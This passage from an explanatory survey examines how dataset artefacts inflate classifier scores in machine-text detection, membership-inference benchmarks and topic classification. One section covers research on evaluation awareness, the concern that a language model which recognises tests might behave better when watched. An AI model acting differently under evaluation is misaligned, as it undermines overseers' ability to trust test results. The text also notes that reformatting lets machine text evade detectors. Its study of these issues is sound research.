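Some transformers have the same limitation. RoBERTa, which keeps line breaks in its input, scored between 0.995 and 0.997 on the three arXiv collections, while DeBERTa, a related model that discards them, scored between 0.69 and 0.77. RoBERTa therefore looks much better at detecting machine-written text on these benchmarks. But when Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested the RoBERTa models on four collections without the formatting difference, macro-F1 was 0.333, the score for giving every text the same label. Training on standardised text raised it to 0.652.

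### Changing the line breaks but not the words

These results show that a model trained on the collections can learn the formatting. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tested whether existing public detectors, trained on other data, respond to it. They took 500 machine-written texts from each collection and reformatted them to resemble its human texts in line length, double spaces, quotation marks and dashes. A program checked that every letter and digit was unchanged. A detector that uses only the wording should give the same answers before and after the change.

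A detector's output might also change simply because the text was edited, whatever the edit. As a control, the researchers reformatted the same texts to match the machine-written ones in the collection, then subtracted the effect of this edit from that of the human formatting.

The detector most sensitive to formatting was chatgpt-detector-roberta, a public model released with a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. Human formatting reversed 42% to 58% of its correct decisions on machine-written arXiv abstracts, beyond the placebo's effect. Its average score for how likely a text was to be machine-written fell by 0.20 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's abstract reports a reversal of 20–27% of correct decisions, but in the detailed results those numbers are the fall in the average score.

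The larger percentages are shares of the abstracts the detector had originally caught, which were only 32% to 44% of the machine-written ones. The reversals therefore amount to 14% to 21% of all the machine-written abstracts. The abstracts it caught may also have been the ones whose formatting already looked most machine-like, which would exaggerate the effect. The fall in the average score avoids this problem because the average includes every machine-written text.

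IDMGSP is a good control because its formatting difference is reversed. About a quarter of its machine-written introductions contain line breaks, and none of the human ones do. Applying the machine formatting reversed 41.8% of correct decisions, while applying the human formatting reversed only 7.9%, as you'd expect if the detector treats line breaks as a sign of a human author. On CHEAT, where the two classes have similar formatting, the edit had almost no effect.

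OpenAI's older detector for GPT-2 text was less sensitive, and its average score fell by 0.12 to 0.14 on the arXiv abstracts. RADAR, which was trained against a program that rewrites text to avoid detection, showed almost no net change in its average score. Removing line breaks from human texts rarely caused them to be labeled machine-written. It reversed at most 2% of correct decisions for any of the three detectors, so the weakness mainly helps people who want machine-written text to pass as human.

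### When the difference in style is real

Standardising the formatting barely changed scores on GPABench2 and CHEAT, where TF-IDF still scores 0.99 or more. Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute this to a real difference in style, including a gap in average word length that reformatting cannot remove. They consider such differences a legitimate signal, unlike line breaks left over from processing.

All the machine-written abstracts in GPABench2 and CHEAT came from ChatGPT, and GPABench2 used only four prompt templates for each task. A word-count model may have learned a real difference between human writing and ChatGPT's responses to those prompts, but that would be of little use for detecting text from another model or a different prompt.

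Tests on other data suggest that this is a serious limitation. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 linguistic features, such as pronoun frequency and sentence length. The best reached an F1 of 0.973 on a collection of essays, news and fiction from the PAN 2025 competition. The same classifiers' F1 fell to between 0.67 and 0.77 on the COLING-2025 competition data, which covers more kinds of text. Always answering "machine-written" might do at least as well. It would score 0.77 if F1 refers to the machine-written class and the test texts have the same balance as the COLING training texts, about 63% of which are machine-written.

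Classifiers trained on COLING scored between 0.78 and 0.83 on PAN, close to their scores on COLING itself. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's greater variety may have helped, but on the same assumptions a classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 0.78 on PAN. The most influential features also differed between the two datasets, so the classifiers had probably learned differences between human and model writing that were specific to each dataset.

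A text's topic can also give away its label. Amangeldi, Alikhanov and colleagues (2026), in *AI Generated Text Detection*, combined two collections of human and machine-written answers and essays. When they divided the texts at random, even logistic regression got suspiciously high scores by learning the vocabulary of particular topics. They then put all the texts on each topic in either the training set or the test set. Logistic regression with TF-IDF classified 99.2% of its training texts correctly but 82.9% of the texts on new topics, where always answering "human" would be right 73% of the time.

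Some stylistic cues carry over to new language models but still aren't reliable evidence of who wrote a text. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that detectors mainly respond to how predictable a text is. Language models tend to choose likely words, so this works even for models the detector wasn't trained on. When Smirnov made a model choose less likely words, 86 of 100 previously detected texts passed as human.

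The same cue leads detectors to mistake people's careful, conventional prose for model output. At its default setting, one detector flagged 70% of formal essays by native English-speaking students and 33.5% of articles from the *New York Times*. None of the remedies Smirnov tried removed these false positives without weakening detection of text from new models.

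## Classes gathered at different times or from different datasets

A text's date can also reveal its label if a dataset's builder takes one class from older texts and the other from newer ones. This often happens in research on membership inference, the task of determining whether a language model's training data included a particular text. For example, an author may want to know whether a company trained a model on their books, or a researcher may want to check whether the training data included a test's questions.

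Researchers call the methods attacks because some are designed to expose private data. Most use the model's predictions. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and training raises these probabilities for the training texts. If a model predicts a text unusually well, that text may therefore have been in its training data.

To measure how well an attack works, you need texts that the model trained on, called members, and texts that it didn't, called non-members. The cleanest way to get them is to set aside a random share of the texts before training. But many developers keep their training data secret, and published training data often comes without a set-aside part. Researchers have therefore built test sets after a model's release, taking members from sources that the developer very probably used, such as older Wikipedia pages, and non-members from pages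 created after training. The labels are then fairly reliable, but every member is older than every non-member.

### Recognising old text without the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate members from non-members in eight test sets without using the language model. Their "blind" classifiers are partial-input baselines because they get the text but not the model whose training data is in question. On a sound test set, they should do no better than guessing.

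One of the eight, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and its non-members from pages from 2023 onwards. Das and colleagues tried a rule that finds all the dates in a text and guesses "member" if the latest is before 2023. At a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning it wrongly flagged one in 20 non-members, the rule found 52.3% of the members. A bag-of-words classifier found 94.7%. The best published attack, which unlike the other two consulted a language model, found 43.2%.

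Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, independently ran a similar check. Their random forest, trained on word counts, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, even with excerpts of only 32 tokens. The most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023".

BookMIA, a set of book excerpts, has less obvious cues. Its members come from books that GPT-3 had memorised, and its non-members from books first published in 2023 or later. Das and colleagues got a ROC-AUC of 0.914 with word counts, compared with 0.880 for the best attack. But some of that score came from recognising particular books and authors, for example by their characters' names. When no author appeared in both the training and test sets, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.803. Meeus and colleagues found that the useful words included "upon" and pieces of contractions such as "didn", so style also differed between the classes.

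The 0.803 is the fairer figure to compare with the attack's 0.880, because the attack doesn't learn characters' names from labelled excerpts. The attack did better than the text alone, and it may well have detected some real memorisation, but its lead over 0.803 is much smaller than its lead over the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The age of a page can help both a word count and an attack that tests whether the page was in a model's training data. A model trained in 2022 will probably predict the text of a page about a 2023 event poorly, because the names and events are new to it. It would predict a page about a 2015 event better, even if that page was not in its training data.

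The blind classifiers' higher scores don't prove that the attacks work this way, because the classifiers learn from labelled members and non-members and most attacks don't. Better evidence comes from The Pile, a public collection of training texts with a randomly chosen test part. Meeus and colleagues ran 11 attacks on six kinds of text from it, and the ROC-AUCs ranged from 0.468 to 0.539. The attack that did best on WikiMIA, with a ROC-AUC of 0.839, scored between 0.491 and 0.529 on these texts. Passages that occur in both the training and test parts of The Pile may explain some of this weakness, because they make non-members look like members.

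### Matching the classes afterwards

Several designers knew about the age problem and tried to make their classes more alike, but Das and colleagues still found differences. The table gives the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would identify 1%.

| Test set | How the designers matched the classes | Best attack | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg books | Same range of publication years | 18.8% | 55.1% |
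| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one | Non-members from just after the training data ends | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI images and captions | Translation and filtering | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | Both classes from close to the same date | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The Gutenberg set and the month-by-month arXiv sets weren't public, so Das and colleagues rebuilt similar ones, and those comparisons are approximate.

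The Gutenberg books in both classes first appeared between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg added the members to its website before February 2019 and the non-members later, and in between it changed the notes at the start of each file. For example, links to the web version of a book ended in ".htm" in older files and ".html" in newer ones. Even without this formatting, Das and colleagues' classifier found 16.6% of the members. When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the ROC-AUC of their word-count classifier fell only from 0.997 to 0.889. Books added later contained fewer old forms such as "mediæval".

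In the first arXiv set, many members were much older than the non-members, all of which dated from March 2023. Das and colleagues guessed "member" if a paper cited only work from before 2022. This rule found 10.6% of the members with no false positives.

Taking the members only from February 2023 removed most of the difference. Some remained because topics can change within a month. March papers were about 25 times as likely to mention "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month. Still, a word-based rule found only 2.7% of the members, and Meeus and colleagues' word counts had a ROC-AUC of 0.534, down from 0.69 for papers spread over many years. That is too close to 0.5 for their test to confirm a difference. However, such matching needs a source that publishes a lot around the right date, and it tests an attack on only a small part of the training data.

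LAION-MI shows that classes can match on average and still differ in rare cases. Its members are images with English captions from LAION, a collection used to train image generators. Its non-members come from a related collection with captions in other languages. The designers machine-translated those captions into English, applied the same image filter to both classes and kept a subset in which a classifier could not easily separate the two classes by their captions. Das and colleagues still found characters that were more common in one class. Non-breaking spaces occurred in 0.30% of members' captions and in no non-members' captions, because the translation program could not produce them. The Cyrillic letter that looks like "o" occurred in 0.23% of members' captions and 0.03% of non-members' captions.

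Each of these characters is rare, but together with other short strings they found 8.9% of the members. An average measure would barely register this. Suppose the classifier only guesses on all the other captions. The ROC curve, which plots the share of members found against the false-positive rate, then runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0.089) and from there to (1, 1). The area under it is

ROC-AUC = (0.01 × 0.089 + 0.99 × 1.089) / 2 = 0.54

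The two classes seem to have been better matched in their images than in their captions. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) trained a classifier on simple image features. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 1.11% of the members, barely above the 1% expected from guessing.

Cleaning can also introduce a difference where there was none. On the random division of The Pile, Meeus and colleagues' word counts had a ROC-AUC between 0.481 and 0.551 for seven kinds of text. One version of MIMIR, a test set based on this division, reduces the overlap between the two parts by excluding every non-member that shares more than 20% of its 7-grams (sequences of seven words or tokens) with the training data. This raised the ROC-AUC of word counts to 0.73 on arXiv papers, 0.78 on medical papers and 0.86 on computer code from GitHub. The filter removes typical non-members, which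 contain a lot of standard wording, but leaves typical members in place. With a milder filter, the ROC-AUC stayed close to 0.5 on everything except the GitHub code.

### Test sets of 2025 and 2026

Some newer test sets have repeated the original flaw. Emelyanov and colleagues tested WikiMIA-24, an update that again compares pages from before 2017 with recent ones. They got a ROC-AUC of 0.999 without a language model, compared with 0.998 for the best attack. WikiMIA-hard was a much better test, with 0.577 for the text alone and 0.640 for the best attack. The original WikiMIA is also still in use. In September 2026, *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* tested a new attack on it and called it a widely used benchmark.

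*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using the order in which a model saw its training data. The developers of Pythia, a family of open language models, shuffled the training texts and saved copies of each model during training. Wang and colleagues took a copy saved before the model had finished its first pass through the data, and labelled the texts it had already seen as members and the rest as non-members. Because the order was random, the classes differ only by chance. A classifier using word counts had a ROC-AUC of 0.505, and one using TF-IDF had 0.503. None of the six attacks did significantly better than guessing on any of the five Pythia models tested, the largest of which has 2.8 billion parameters.

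Despite this result, models can still reveal their training data. In another experiment, Meeus and colleagues tested attacks on random-looking sequences that researchers had inserted into a model's training data. For sequences that the model had seen 1,000 times, the best attack had a ROC-AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.543 for word counts. Ordinary training texts repeat far less often. The checkpoint method also works only if a developer publishes the training data, the saved copies of the model and the exact order of the texts, which few do.

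In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected non-members for OLMo 2, another open model, from the same sources as its training data and removed any that overlapped too much with that data. They then searched the training data for a set of members with similar word frequencies and, where available, similar dates and quality scores. A bag-of-words classifier had an average ROC-AUC of 0.50 across nine kinds of text, with a maximum of 0.52. The best of 18 attacks averaged 0.68.

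Shi and colleagues also made a second version in which they chose the members at random instead of matching them. The ROC-AUC of individual attacks changed by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, one attack's score rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31. Mismatched classes can therefore hide a working attack or make a useless one look effective.

The bag-of-words check is weaker evidence here than for the Pythia test set. Shi and colleagues chose the members so that their word frequencies would match, so a classifier based on word frequencies was almost certain to fail. The texts could still differ in word order or in how formulaic they are, especially since the overlap filter applied only to the non-members. But some of the attacks' success is probably real. On a set of school mathematics problems, the best attack had a ROC-AUC of 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.99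 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Both models were tested on the same problems, so a difference between the texts can't easily explain the improvement.

### Test questions and everyday requests

Research on evaluation awareness has a similar problem. Researchers in this area study whether a language model can distinguish a test from real use, because a model that can might behave better when it is being tested. The examples of tests usually come from benchmarks and the examples of real use from collections of chats, so the two look very different. Benchmark questions often have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, while chat requests are mostly free text.

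Much of this research uses linear probes instead of word counts. A probe is a linear classifier whose features are activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes a text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a TF-IDF model with logistic regression as the same kind of classifier, with word counts in place of activations. Activations can represent meaning and context that word counts miss, but a probe can still learn a shortcut.

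*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports a probe that separates test prompts from real-use prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.816. Prompt length alone scored 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned something more meaningful. But neither of these measures captures the layout of a multiple-choice question, and they noticed that the prompts their probe classed as tests often had more structure or formatting.

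Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this by varying purpose and format separately. The experiment used linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The four groups of prompts were:

- benchmark questions in their usual format
- casual prompts that stand in for tests, taken from the openings of dialogues in MuTual, a reasoning benchmark
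- real requests to a chatbot, from a collection called ShareGPT
- ShareGPT requests that another language model had rewritten in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions

Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and unaltered ShareGPT requests of matching length, and a second probe on all four groups, so that each format occurred with each purpose. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

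| Purpose | Format | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Real use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first probe had learned the format. In its training data, the prompts that looked like benchmark questions were exactly the ones in which someone was testing the model, just as publisher matched truth in the fake-news data. The results were almost identical in every layer Devbunova reports. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the cue was layout rather than formality.

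The rewriting model had mistakenly added answers to some of the requests. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the first probe classified only 55% to 70% of the rewritten multiple-choice requests as tests. The answers had partly hidden another artefact, because real benchmark questions don't come with their answers filled in.

The fall from 94.5% to 7.2% shows that a linear probe can separate the groups without relying on format alone. The data are not enough to support Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned to recognise the purpose of a prompt, because the source of a prompt still determined its label. All the casual tests came from MuTual and all the real requests from ShareGPT. The MuTual prompts were also shorter than the others. The second probe could have learned to recognise these datasets, and the test could not rule this out because its prompts came from the same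 ones. Checking this would require testing the probe on a dataset left out of its training.

Devbunova acknowledges that the study uses only linear probes on one model, and that some of the groups are stand-ins. For example, the opening line of a MuTual dialogue may give a reader no reason to think of a test.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompts with many more models, but asked the models directly whether each prompt was a test. The best of 32 runs had a ROC-AUC of 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.508 on Devbunova's prompts, which suggests that it had mostly been responding to format. As with the probes, the scores could also be lower because the stand-in for a test was unclear.

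Nayan and colleagues argue that the models' activations contain a signal that doesn't depend on format. On a different dataset, rewriting the prompts reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original prompts kept a ROC-AUC of at least 0.98. But that dataset didn't vary format independently of purpose, so the probe may have used other differences that survived the rewriting. On Devbunova's prompts, probes for ten Gemma models scored between 0.63 and 0.75 in their best layer. Nayan and colleagues picked that layer by its score on the same prompts, though, and the average over all layers was only 0.46 to 0.60.

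Larger models may depend less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain why a prompt looked like a test or like real use. Formatting and artificial-looking details, such as made-up websites, accounted for over 90% of the reasons from models under 5 billion parameters and about 60% from models around 12 billion. A model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, so this is only indirect evidence about what a probe would find in a larger model.

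## When vocabulary is the task, and when a word cue counts as an artefact

The word cues in the last four sections were mostly side effects of how people collected or wrote the texts. But words can also predict a label because they describe what the label is about, as "goalkeeper" and "penalty" do in a sports headline.

R8, a set of Reuters newswire stories from 1987 on eight topics, is a good example because all its texts have the same publisher, so differences between publishers can't explain high scores on it. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022) found that a linear support vector machine counting single words classified 97.5% of the test stories correctly. DeBERTa, the best transformer they trained, reached 98.3%, which is about 18 fewer errors on 2,189 stories.

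### Where word counts are enough

In DBpedia, another standard benchmark, the task is to classify Wikipedia articles into categories such as company, athlete or natural place. The input is the article's title and opening summary, which usually states what the subject is, so a word like "footballer" or "river" is close to being the label itself. BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa all scored about 99.3% in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026). Scherp and colleagues used a harder version with 298 classes. A small neural network given only TF-IDF values had an F1 of 0.949, compared with 0.977 for BERT. With plain counts its F1 was 0.895, so reweighting the words closed about two thirds of the gap to BERT.

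AG News has 120,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts, divided equally among world news, sport, business, and science and technology. *ADE* (2026) considers the 14-class DBpedia more challenging because its labels are more specific, but transformers do better on it than on AG News. The number of classes seems to matter less than how clearly a text's words indicate its class. A story about a government suing a company could be world news or business, and its words may not be enough to tell which.

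Published results on AG News differ on whether transformers beat word counts. In *Evaluating Text Classification*, Reusens, Stevens and colleagues report an F1 of 0.91 for TF-IDF with logistic regression and 0.89 for RoBERTa. But *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* reports 0.947 for RoBERTa, so the lower score probably reflects how Reusens and colleagues trained the model. Scherp and colleagues found that BERT's published accuracy on the same data and split can vary by up to 13 points, and they attribute such differences to training settings such as the learning rate. With an F1 of 0.947, RoBERTa makes roughly 40% fewer errors than the word-count model.

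The table compares word counts with fine-tuned transformers (transformers trained further on the task). The figures for AG News, 20 Newsgroups and Amazon come from Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, who used about 10,000 training texts per dataset. The other figures come from Scherp and colleagues. DBpedia and GoEmotions scores are F1 multiplied by 100, and the rest are accuracy in per cent.

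| Dataset | What the label records | Word counts | Transformer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R8 | Topic of a news story | 97.5 | 98.3 | 0.8 |
| DBpedia, 298 classes | Category of a Wikipedia article | 94.9 | 97.7 | 2.8 |
| AG News | Topic of a news story | 89.1 | 93.3 | 4.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups, headers removed | Discussion group | 71.2 | 76.3 | 5.1 |
| Ohsumed | Disease in a medical abstract | 67.4 | 75.9 | 8.5 |
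| Amazon | Positive or negative product review | 88.2 | 97.2 | 9.0 |
| MR | Positive or negative film review | 76.4 | 90.0 | 13.6 |
| GoEmotions | Emotion in a Reddit comment | 40.1 | 56.5 | 16.4 |

Transformers outperform word-count models most on opinions and emotions, where words such as "not" change the meaning of others. The gap is also fairly large on Ohsumed, a topic task, perhaps because it has only 3,357 training abstracts for 23 diseases, and small training sets hurt word-count models more than transformers.

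*Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification* (2021) proposes measuring how much of the gap comes from word order by switching off the part of BERT that records word positions. In Scherp and colleagues' tests, this lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 97.4% on R8 and from 86.6% to 80.4% on the MR film reviews. Even without positions, BERT beat the word-count model on the film reviews by four points, so part of its advantage comes from having more information about the words themselves. The experiment probably exaggerates the value of order, because BERT was originally trained with positions and may work badly without them. On Ohsumed and 20 Newsgroups, BERT without positions did worse than the word-count model.

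Word counts sometimes beat transformers. Lin and colleagues got a micro-F1 of 78.9 with a linear model on US Supreme Court opinions, where the task is to name the area of law. The best of seven transformers in an earlier study had reached 76.6. But on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where the task is to predict from the facts which rights the court found violated, BERT scored 71.2 and the linear model 68.6. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers scored 89.9% across six tasks, compared with 84.2% for a small fine-tuned transformer. That comparison did not test whether the classifiers would still work on text with different wording.

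Language models that get only instructions, with no training examples, don't reliably beat word counts at classifying topics either. Sada and colleagues tested five such models on AG News. The models scored between 83.2% and 89.0%, compared with 89.1% for naive Bayes. Each language model classified only 500 texts, so its score has a margin of error of nearly three points. In a further experiment, the best of the five did better than naive Bayes, scoring 88.8% against 85.6%. However, that model took over 13 seconds per text, while naive Bayes took 0.03 milliseconds.

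On Amazon reviews, all five models scored at least 97.4%, far above naive Bayes. Sada and colleagues suspect that these old, public reviews were in the models' training data. On sentiment data that was less likely to have been in the training data, naive Bayes scored 81.7% and the language model scored 73.0%.

Spam is a less clear case than topic. An email is spam because the recipient didn't ask for it, which isn't a fact about its words. But someone selling pills by email has to mention them or link to them, so the vocabulary follows from the purpose of the message. Unlike sports reporters, spammers also have a reason to avoid the words a classifier relies on.

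### Should any single word predict the label?

In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue that in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. They define a competency problem as one in which all labels remain equally likely once you know that a text contains any particular word.

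They also explain why real datasets rarely meet this condition. Suppose "amazing" would naturally occur equally often in positive and negative examples, but people making a dataset reject a negative example containing it with probability r. Then the positive share of examples containing the word is 1/(2 − r), which is 65% if r is 0.46 and 52% even if r is only 0.08. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't change this share and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

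To detect such words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with a particular label, and p₀ is the share you would expect if the word were unrelated to the label. The result is the difference between p and p₀, measured in standard errors.

With two equally common labels, p₀ is 0.5. If 130 of a word's 200 occurrences are in positive texts, p is 0.65 and z is 0.15/0.0354 = 4.2. If 52% of another word's 20,000 occurrences are in positive texts, z is 0.02/0.00354 = 5.7. The second word has a higher z although it is a much weaker cue. Seeing it changes even odds to only 1.08 to 1, compared with 1.86 to 1 for the first word. About eight independent words like the second would provide as much evidence as one like the first.

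Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which workers wrote the hypotheses on request. To avoid flagging words by chance, they divided a significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which requires a z of about 5. By that standard, the 52% word in the example would count as an artefact, but not the 65% word. The test shows whether a correlation is likely to be real, but not whether it is strong enough to matter or has a legitimate cause.

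Weak cues can still affect a model when there are many of them. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to", neither of which obviously suggests that label. Gardner and colleagues gave single words, with no other text, to a version of ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) trained on SNLI. On average, the model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word was among the 50 with the highest z for that label than when it was among the 50 with the lowest. They acknowledge that a single word is an unnatural input and may not show how the model treats that word in a sentence.

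They also narrow their claim with two concessions. They accept that using "amazing" is helpful if the goal is only to sort film reviews accurately. They also exempt some word pairs with very strong correlations in another dataset, where the task is to decide whether a phrase belongs with the verb or the noun, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". A phrase starting with "of" almost never belongs with the verb "have", so they don't count that pair as an artefact. This exemption relies on knowledge of English grammar, since the statistics look the same as for an artefact.

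### Pizza and "amazing"

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) argues that this kind of outside knowledge is always necessary. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might predict a positive review, if reviewers like pizza. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. Eisenstein calls a label counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word never changes the label. The worrying cues are words that predict the label even though the label is invariant to them.

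Eisenstein uses a toy grammar that generates reviews of pizza and sushi to show how such a cue arises. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, while negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews each have probability (1 − α)/4. A pizza review is therefore positive with probability (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.6, the rule "pizza means positive" is right 80% of the time. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, α might be −0.6, and the same rule would be right only 20% of the time. The meaning of "amazing" is much less likely to change between groups of reviewers.

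In the toy grammar, a word can also matter without predicting the label by itself. Suppose half of positive reviews say something "was great" and half say it "wasn't disappointing", while half of negative reviews say it "was disappointing" and half say it "wasn't great". "Great" is then equally common in both classes, although replacing it with "disappointing" always reverses the label. This balance requires people to use negation half the time. If they use it in only 10% of reviews, 90% of the reviews containing "great" are positive, even with no bias in data collection. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word in real data will predict the label to some extent, so the z test by itself can't identify the harmful ones.

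*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two tests for a trained model. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the type of food, and checks that the model's answer stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label and checks that the answer changes too. Both tests require someone to decide which changes should matter.

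The word "not" can reverse a review's label, so a model should not ignore it, but its presence alone doesn't show whether the review is positive. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) therefore separates cues that are irrelevant to the label from cues that the label depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. For the second kind, it rejects the requirements that a cue should not predict the label and that changing the cue should make no difference.

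### What balancing would remove

If every word cue is suspect, a dataset's builder could add or remove examples until each word is equally common under every label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this either leaves shortcuts in place or removes what a model needs to learn. They give an example with four training texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
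| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misjudge "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding a copy of each text with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. In longer texts, balancing pairs would still leave longer combinations to learn from, but balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would again leave nothing.

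Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that balancing removes useful knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else about a situation can reasonably assume this. A model trained on data with equal numbers of happy and unhappy recipients could not learn it. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between professions and gender, which they want models to avoid.

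Such default assumptions can also mislead. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave RoBERTa a sentence in which the writer says that, to their "great surprise", a movie differed from what they expected. The writer could be pleased or disappointed, but the model labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest that a model should be able to decline to answer in such cases.

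They argue against trying to balance everything, but they agree that balancing can remove some harmful correlations. Their argument therefore gives no reason to keep a leftover website tag in a dataset.

### A topic word, a spam word and a news-agency tag

The word "goalkeeper" shows how the three positions differ. Suppose it occurs in 100 headlines in a set with four equal classes, and 98 of them are sport. With p₀ = 0.25, z is 16.9, so Gardner and colleagues' test flags the word. They could reply that sorting headlines by topic doesn't measure language understanding, but that judgement doesn't come from the test. Under Eisenstein's approach, the word is legitimate because changing "Goalkeeper resigns" to "Minister resigns" changes the topic. The same change in a long match report would leave the topic the same, but only because many other words also show that the report is about football.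 Schwartz and Stanovsky would keep the word too, since balancing it would require as many goalkeepers in business news as in sport.

These accounts disagree more about "pharmaceutical" in a spam filter. The word would probably fail the z test. Adding it to a colleague's email doesn't turn the email into spam, so by Eisenstein's standard it looks more like "pizza" than "amazing". Yet for most people an unexpected email about pharmaceuticals is likely to be spam, and this is the sort of default knowledge that Schwartz and Stanovsky want models to keep. The assumption would be wrong at a drug company, where genuine emails use the word every day.

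The news-agency tag in the ISOT fake-news corpus has a z of about 150 and is clearly an artefact by Eisenstein's standard, because typing "(Reuters)" at the start of a false story doesn't make it true. Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument is less decisive here. Reuters stories are usually accurate, so a reader with no other information could sensibly trust the tag. But a classifier trained on ISOT also learns that a story without the tag is probably false, which is wrong for accurate stories from other publishers.

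### Would the cue still work in use?

These cases suggest judging a cue by whether it would still predict the label wherever the classifier will be used. "Goalkeeper" passes this test for almost any English-language news site. "Pharmaceutical" passes for a typical personal inbox but not for a drug company's. The Reuters tag fails for any service that checks stories from several publishers. Clickbait style is borderline, because a chatty tone may help separate publishers but be of little use within one newspaper.

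"Predict" should mean that the ratio of the word's frequency in one class to its frequency in the other stays about the same. Among texts containing the word, the share that belong to a class is a poor measure, because it also falls when the class becomes rarer.

Stop words failed the criterion in an experiment by Liusie and colleagues. They trained BERT on complete film reviews from IMDb, then tested it on only the stop words of other texts, in random order. It was right 57.7% of the time on IMDb, 53.7% on reviews from another film site and 50.0% on tweets, which is no better than guessing. With complete texts, its accuracy also fell, from 94.2% on IMDb to 82.1% on the other reviews and 71.2% on tweets, but stayed well above chance. So even cues that pass can predict less well in a new setting, and how much loss is acceptable depends on the use.

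The criterion depends on where the classifier will be used, which a benchmark's builder often can't know. The same word can also be a legitimate cue for one purpose and an artefact for another. A shop sorting its product reviews can rely on "amazing", because few customers write "not amazing". A researcher testing whether a model understands negation needs texts in which "amazing" and "not amazing" are equally common, so that the word alone doesn't predict the label.

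## What a score near the maximum can still tell you

When almost every system passes a test, few errors are left to compare, so you can learn little from the scores about which system is better. This is true whether the systems use legitimate word cues or artefacts.

### The uncertainty of 99%

If a classifier labels a share p of n test texts correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For 99% accuracy on 1,000 texts, the standard error is √(0.99 × 0.01/1,000) = 0.0031, so the interval is 99% plus or minus 0.6 points. With 7,600 texts, the size of the AG News test set, the margin is 0.2 points. For Verma's best linear fake-news model, the formula gives 98.9% to 99.3%, the same range Verma got by repeatedly resampling the test articles.

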